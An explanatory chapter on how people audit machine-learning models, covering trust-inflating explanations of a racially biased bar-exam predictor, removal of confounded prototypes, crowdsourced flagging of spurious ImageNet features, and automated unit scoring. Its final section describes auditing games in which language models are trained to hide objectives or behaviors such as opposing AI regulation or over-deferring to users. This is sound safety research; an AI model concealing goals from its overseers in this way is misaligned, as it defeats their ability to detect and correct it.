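An explanation can contain only true information and still increase trust in a bad model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested this with a model that predicts who will pass the American bar exam. The model predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, it is 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone will pass.

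The researchers divided 83 people into three groups. Everyone saw eight candidates' profiles, the model's prediction for each, and a note about the university that had developed the model. The "Baseline" group saw nothing more. The "Model" group also saw accuracy statistics. The "Everything" group saw those statistics, charts of each candidate's scores, and the three most similar candidates in the training data. Participants judged whether each candidate would pass, then rated the model.

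| Measure | Baseline | Model | Everything | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 69.5% (both groups) | 69.5% (both groups) | 82.6% | 14% |
| Over-reliance (share of errors) | 75.3% (both groups) | 75.3% (both groups) | 89.3% | 11% |
| Trust score | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 | 11% |
| Racial fairness (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 8% |

The last column gives the share of the variation between people explained by the type of display, calculated from the published test statistics as $2F/(2F+80)$. These effects are sizable for a change of display, but the estimates are imprecise because each group had only 27 or 28 people. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups.

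Only the "Everything" display included training examples, and it also added charts, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the examples. The similar candidates or the charts may have increased agreement, or people may have deferred to the display because it showed more information. The examples can't explain the higher fairness rating, because it was just as high in the group that saw accuracy statistics and no examples.

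The similar candidates were nevertheless misleading in the same way as the woodpecker's red crown. They resembled the candidate in grades and other details, so the model seemed to have used those details, but it had used only race and gender. The display also gave the similar candidates' real exam results, which were mixed, instead of the model's predictions for them. The predictions would have shown that the model predicted that every Black man would fail. Class agreement can likewise give people false confidence in a confounded image classifier.

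An auditor could ask to see the model's prediction for each similar candidate and for a candidate who differs only in race. If the prediction changes with race alone, the fault is obvious. Correll and colleagues did not test such a display, but they did test showing people less. The "Baseline" group, which saw less, mentioned problems with race or gender more often than the other groups, but only 12 of its 28 members did so. Nobody in any group fully worked out the model's rule.

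## Checking thousands of units

A trained classifier usually has far more units than an auditor can examine closely. A ProtoPNet for 200 bird species can have 2,000 prototypes, and ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer. With so many units, the auditor has only seconds for each one, and even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

### Removing confounded prototypes by hand

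Donnelly and colleagues (2025) had laypeople work through a whole network in one sitting. The researchers pasted a colored square at a random position on every training photograph of 100 of the 200 CUB species, with a different color for each species. Each square was a fifth of the photograph's width and height. From the networks they trained, they chose one that did much better on training photographs than on clean ones, a sign that it had learned the squares.

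That network had 1,509 prototypes. The researchers judged 27 of them clearly confounded, because the highlighted box showed only a square and the three most similar training patches were squares too. The base rate was 1.8%, far lower than in most experiments with human auditors.

Participants recruited through Prolific had to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a colored square, as quickly as possible. They knew what fault to look for before they started. The software updated the network within seconds of each removal.

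The researchers rejected 20 of the 51 people who finished, either for removing two or fewer of the 27 prototypes or for removing more than two that came from photographs without a square. The other 31 took an average of 33.6 minutes and removed an average of 80.8 prototypes (standard deviation 44.6). If they looked at all 1,509, they spent about 1.3 seconds on each. Bontempelli's participants needed six seconds per image, and at that pace a single pass would have taken two and a half hours. Only four of the 51 earned the bonus for correcting every error within 30 minutes, though others may have found all 27 more slowly.

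The exclusions make the participants look better than they were. The rules removed people for missing faults and for raising false alarms, the two errors that a study of auditors should count. Rejecting careless workers was still reasonable for the study's main purpose, which was to test editing software. The researchers didn't publish hit rates for either group or how many people broke each rule. As an invented example, if the 31 people kept found 80% of the confounded prototypes on average and the 20 excluded found 5%, the average for all 51 would be about 51%. The consent form also told participants that they would lose their pay if they broke the rules, which may have made them more careful than an ordinary auditor.

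On average, each of the 31 removed at least 54 prototypes that were not among the 27. Some of these removals were probably correct, because the researchers had listed only prototypes that showed nothing but a square. A prototype that showed most of a square and a bit of wing was not on the list. Nearly all the extra removals must have come from photographs with squares, since the rules allowed only two removals from other photographs. Some of those prototypes may have responded partly to a square, and others to a part of the bird away from the square.

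Donnelly and colleagues examined the results of one participant picked at random from those who had found all 27 on the list. This person had also wrongly removed some prototypes that did not focus on squares, and had missed seven whose boxes were mostly filled by a square.

The corrected networks were only 0.5 percentage points less accurate on average, but this is weak evidence that participants removed the right prototypes. In a separate test, accuracy was maintained even when the software removed up to 100 prototypes at random.

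The researchers compared only editing methods and applied each to the same participants' removals. Their own software took an average of 2.1 minutes of computing time, and ProtoPDebug took 93.7. As in the lay experiment with ProtoPDebug, no group searched with heatmaps, nearest neighbors or plain photographs, so we don't know whether people find the squares better with prototypes than with those displays.

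Plain photographs could have been a strong baseline. Three random training photographs from each species would make only 600 images, and all three from an affected species would have a square of the same color. An auditor could see from them that the data were faulty, but not which prototypes had learned the fault.

### How false alarms add up

Leaving out the 27 clearly confounded prototypes, the network had 1,482 others. If all of those were sound, an auditor with a false-alarm rate of 5% would wrongly remove about

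$$0.05 \times 1{,}482 \approx 74 .$$

Even if the auditor also found all 27 confounded prototypes, only 27% of the removals would be correct. The false-alarm rate would have to be below 1.8% for correct removals to outnumber wrong ones.

Participants' results fit this calculation fairly well. If every removal beyond the 27 was a mistake, their average false-alarm rate was between 3.6% and 5.2%, depending on how many of the 27 they found. The true rate was lower if some of those extra prototypes did respond to squares.

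The effect of a wrong removal depends on what the software does next. Donnelly and colleagues' software adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, and it blocks any removal that would make the network much worse. They demonstrated this on a classifier of skin lesions with 21 prototypes. They flagged ten that didn't focus on the lesion or that duplicated another prototype, and the software let them remove nine. When they forced it to remove the tenth, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 57.9%.

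The refusal protects a user who has rejected a useful prototype by mistake. But the tenth prototype seemed confounded, so the refusal might also mean that the network depends heavily on a confounder. An auditor should investigate such a prototype before agreeing to keep it.

### Dividing the work among crowdworkers

An ImageNet classifier with 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer and 1,000 classes has more than two million neuron-class pairs. A neuron that responds to water may be fair evidence for "lakeside" but a confounder for "duck", so an auditor would have to judge each pair separately.

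Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, reduced the number of pairs and shared the rest among workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site. They first ranked the neurons for each class by

$$\text{importance}_{ij} = w_{ij}\, \bar r_j(i) ,$$

where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the average activation of neuron $j$ over the training images that the network assigns to class $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from that neuron to the class score. A neuron ranks high if it is usually active for the class and adds a lot to its score. Singla and Feizi took the top five neurons for each of 232 classes, or 1,160 pairs. They used an adversarially trained network, because the neurons in such networks often respond to things that people can recognize.

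Five workers judged each pair. They saw the five images that activated the neuron most, a heatmap of the relevant region in each, and versions of the images altered to activate the neuron more. They also saw the definition of the class and three sample photographs of it. Each worker then said whether the neuron's feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi labeled the feature spurious, their term for a confounder.

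A majority rule can reduce both kinds of error. If each worker independently recognizes a confounder 80% of the time, at least three of five will do so with probability

$$\sum_{m=3}^{5} \binom{5}{m}\, 0.8^{m}\, 0.2^{5-m} \approx 0.94 .$$

If each worker has a false-alarm rate of 10%, a majority vote of five workers has a rate of about 0.9%, so wrong flags per 1,000 sound features would fall from 100 to about 9. This requires five times as many judgments, 5,800 in this case. The real reduction is probably smaller, because workers who see the same misleading display tend to make the same mistake.

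The workers flagged 160 features in 93 classes. For three classes, "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", they flagged all five features. They flagged more of the features ranked fourth and fifth than of those ranked higher, so Singla and Feizi suggest that a thorough audit may need to check more than the top five.

The researchers also checked whether each flagged neuron responded to the same thing in more images. They took the class's 65 training images that most activated the neuron and asked workers to compare the first five with the last five. For 152 of the 160 features, most workers said the heatmaps marked the same thing. This partly addresses the concern that a unit's top examples can suggest a meaning its other examples don't share, but the 65 images are only the top 5% of one class in one dataset.

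Workers judged only where a feature was, so Singla and Feizi used software to test how much classifiers relied on it. They added noise to the highlighted regions and measured the drop in accuracy. A standard network recognized drakes (male ducks) 95.4% of the time. Noise on any one background feature, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any one feature of the duck lowered it by at most 4.6.

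Drakes were an extreme case. Across all 232 classes, accuracy dropped by similar amounts whether the noise covered confounders or the objects. A feature the workers flagged is therefore a candidate for further testing, since the label alone doesn't show how much harm the feature does.

The labels can still help with training. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) used an extended version of the dataset to train networks to rely less on the flagged regions. The best combination of methods raised accuracy based on the objects themselves by 11.84% without lowering ordinary accuracy.

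### Auditing all of ImageNet in 13 hours

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) had one person go through all 1,000 ImageNet classes. This person judged combinations of neurons rather than single neurons, because the top neurons for a class often respond to very similar images.

For each class, the researchers calculated how much every neuron added to the class score of each training image. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the combinations of neurons that varied most from image to image. The score of class $k$ becomes

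$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) ,$$

where $c_k$ is constant for the class and $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the amount that component $l$ adds for image $x$. One component of the class "hummingbird" was highest for photographs with a bird feeder, which suggested that the network treated feeders as evidence of hummingbirds.

To select components for review, the software took the 128 that varied most and generated an image for each. It started from plain gray and changed the pixels to raise $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ as much as possible within a fixed limit. It then kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A component deserves attention if, for example, its image shows a feeder and no bird, but the network still classifies it as a hummingbird.

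The labeler, a machine-learning researcher, saw this generated image, the five training images with the highest $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ and a heatmap for each of these six images. A component counted as spurious only if the generated image, the training images and the heatmaps all pointed to something other than the class object.

The labeling took about 45 seconds per class, or 4.5 seconds for each of the 10,000 components, and 13 hours in all. The labeler flagged 337 components, and a second person checked those and rejected 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes. Rechecking only the flagged components takes little time, since they made up 3.4% of the total, although it can't recover anything the labeler missed, only remove false alarms.

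To confirm that the features were harmful, Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million photographs for ones that showed the feature without the class object. They found photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four classifiers all labeled "hummingbird". In two published examples, the classifiers chose "hummingbird" even though the feeder had bees on it and "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

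The researchers then built a test set of 75 such photographs for each of 100 flagged features. These photographs give more direct evidence than adding noise does, because the confounder alone triggers the prediction in a real photograph. But the researchers accepted a photograph only if at least two of the four classifiers made the mistake, so the test set can't be used to estimate how often the mistake occurs in general.

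They also corrected the network by setting the positive contributions of the flagged components to zero. On their test set, they measured how often a real photograph of a class received a higher probability for that class than a photograph showing only the confounder. This rate rose from 63.0% to 76.3% on average, while ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. A few seconds of human judgment per component can therefore be enough for a useful but incomplete correction.

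According to Neuhaus and colleagues, the *Salient ImageNet* method flagged more features, 630 in 357 classes, when applied to all of ImageNet. It used looser criteria and a different network, so the totals are hard to compare. Even so, it missed the hummingbird feeder, visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs. Neither team planted known faults among the units, so we can't calculate a hit rate for either audit.

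Both displays combined training images with heatmaps and artificial images, so the two projects don't show which kind of explanation helped more. Singla and Feizi give examples of why one kind may not be enough. For one neuron, the images had ground, water and sky in common, and the heatmap showed that the neuron responded to the ground. For another, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the altered image made clear that the neuron responded to the wires. To separate the effects, an experiment would have to omit one part of the display for some workers.

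### Screening units by software

Checking only a few units per class saves a lot of time, but people never see the faults in the rest. Suppose a network has 10,000 units, 200 of them confounded, and an auditor spends six seconds on each unit, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Suppose too that software can narrow the units down to 1,000, including 140 of the confounded ones.

| Procedure | Confounded units found | False alarms | Precision | Viewing time |
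|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check all units | 160 | 980 | 14% | 16.7 hours |
| Check only the 1,000 selected by software | 112 | 86 | 57% | 1.7 hours |
| Check all units, then have a second person recheck the flags | 128 | 98 | 57% | 18.6 hours |

Software screening takes a tenth of the time and makes the flags far more reliable, but the auditor finds 48 fewer faults. Adding a second person instead can make the flags equally reliable with fewer missed faults, but takes about two hours longer than checking all units once. The last row again assumes that mistakes are independent, which is optimistic.

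One possible way to screen units is to score how easily people can understand each one. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated a test that researchers had previously given to people. In that test, participants see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images, $q^+$ and $q^-$, activates the unit more.

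The automated version replaces the person with DreamSim, software that estimates how similar two images look to people. With $s(q, E)$ for the average similarity between image $q$ and a set of examples $E$, it calculates

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-), \qquad p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big) ,$$

where $E^+$ contains the strongly activating examples and $E^-$ the weakly activating ones. The function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability of choosing correctly, and $\alpha$ (here a single number) controls how confident that choice is. The unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of new images. A score near 1 means that the examples make the unit's behavior easy to predict, and 0.5 is what guessing would give.

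Zimmermann and colleagues compared their software's scores with human results for 767 units, each tested on about 30 people. The correlation was 0.80, and they estimated that noise in the human results would limit even a perfect score to about 0.82. They then used the score to pick the easiest and hardest units in two networks and tested these on 236 new participants. People did best on the units rated easiest and worst on those rated hardest.

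The human results for the 767 units came from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), whose dataset contains over 130,000 responses. That study also tested simpler predictors, but neither the contrast within a unit's activation map nor the sparseness of its activations was meaningfully related to how well people understood the unit.

Collecting the human results cost at least $12,000, or about $16 per unit. Zimmermann and colleagues later scored more than 70 million units from 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars at that price. They also found that models that classified better tended to have less understandable units, so auditing models by looking at their units may become harder as classifiers improve.

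A unit can be easy to understand and still be confounded. A prototype that responds only to orange squares should score very well, because the strongly activating images all contain one. An auditor who reviewed only low-scoring units would miss it. Reviewing only high-scoring units would also be a mistake, because it would skip faults that are hard to see. The score is more useful for planning how to review each unit. A quick look may be enough for a high-scoring unit, while a low-scoring one may need more examples or a specialist. The test also uses only images with extreme activations, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the unit's apparent meaning holds for other images.

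Other automatic scores have the same limitation. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces measures of how clear a unit's examples are, whether they show several distinct things and how much units overlap. Its user studies test whether the measures of clarity, similarity and mixed meanings match human perception. A measure of overlap could save an auditor time by grouping near-duplicate units for review, but it doesn't show which group is faulty.

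For language models, software commonly writes a description of what activates a unit, then scores it by how well it predicts the unit's activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that one redesign of this process cut its cost about 150-fold. The score measures whether a description is accurate, but someone still has to decide whether the behavior it describes is a fault.

### Choosing a few documents from thousands

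Influence rankings for language models need a similar selection step, because nobody can read thousands of ranked documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, studied how to select from one to 25 of those documents. They trained three small language models to follow instructions, then ranked about 86,600 training documents for each of 1,000 test cases.

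Simply taking the top of the ranking has two drawbacks. The same outliers can rank high for many unrelated test cases, and several of the top documents may be nearly identical. Schoenegger and Roth therefore judged the selected documents as a set, by how well a weighted average of their gradients $g_i$ reproduces the gradient $g$ of the test case:

$$R = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g - \sum_i t_i\, g_i \rVert^2} , \qquad t_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i t_i = 1 .$$

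They report $R$ in decibels, calculated as $10 \log_{10} R$. At 0 dB, the documents reproduce the gradient no better than a vector of zeros would. The average scores for sets of ten documents in one comparison were:

| How the ten documents were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Most influential | −22.9 dB |
| At random | −2.6 dB |
| Least influential | −0.1 dB |
| Most words in common with the test case | +22.2 dB |
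| Words in common, with less repetition | +30.0 dB |

Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the most influential documents make a worse explanation than random ones. A score of −22.9 dB means the squared error is more than 190 times the squared length of the gradient. The way they defined the score may explain part of this result. Because the weights must add up to 1, the average can't shrink a set of very large gradients, so outliers tend to produce large errors. Documents with gradients close to zero would score about 0 dB without explaining anything, which may be why the least influential ones seem to do well.

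The researchers tested the score by training each model for one step on the selected documents and checking whether this made its original output more likely than a step on random documents did. The correlation between this effect and the score was only 0.09 across all selections, but 0.58 among those that scored above 0 dB. The score is therefore informative for good selections but of little use for distinguishing between poor ones. The most influential, random and least influential documents all scored below 0 dB on average, so the test doesn't confirm the ranking among them.

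No participants read the documents, and Schoenegger and Roth say that measuring the documents' value to users would require separate studies. The score is meant to identify good explanations, so it favors documents that support the prediction and penalizes outliers, but an auditor looking for wrong labels may want those outliers.

Removing near-duplicates can also hide a fault. An auditor may notice a hospital tag that appears in eight of the ten most influential radiographs, but is much less likely to see the pattern if the software treats those eight as near-duplicates and keeps only one. A simple remedy would be to show how many similar examples each selected one represents.

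### Auditing whole language models

Some researchers measure whether a tool improves the result of an audit instead of checking individual units. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes this approach as an auditing game. Researchers train a model to have a behavior that it doesn't reveal, and a blinded auditor tries to identify the behavior. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, for example, the model had a hidden objective. A tool is useful to the extent that auditors do better with it than without it. The ImageNet audits did not include this comparison.

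In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models for such games, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring too much to the user. A software agent did the auditing. Several tools that had done well when tested alone did not improve the agent's results. Tools that inspect a model's internal workings sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompt the model and examine its answers.

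This is a reason to be cautious about automatic scores for units, because a tool can work as designed without making an audit more successful. The results don't show which tools would help people, who read far more slowly than software and may notice different things. They also depend on how the researchers planted the behavior, since models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. *Would this change your answer?* adds that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviors would help as much with natural ones.
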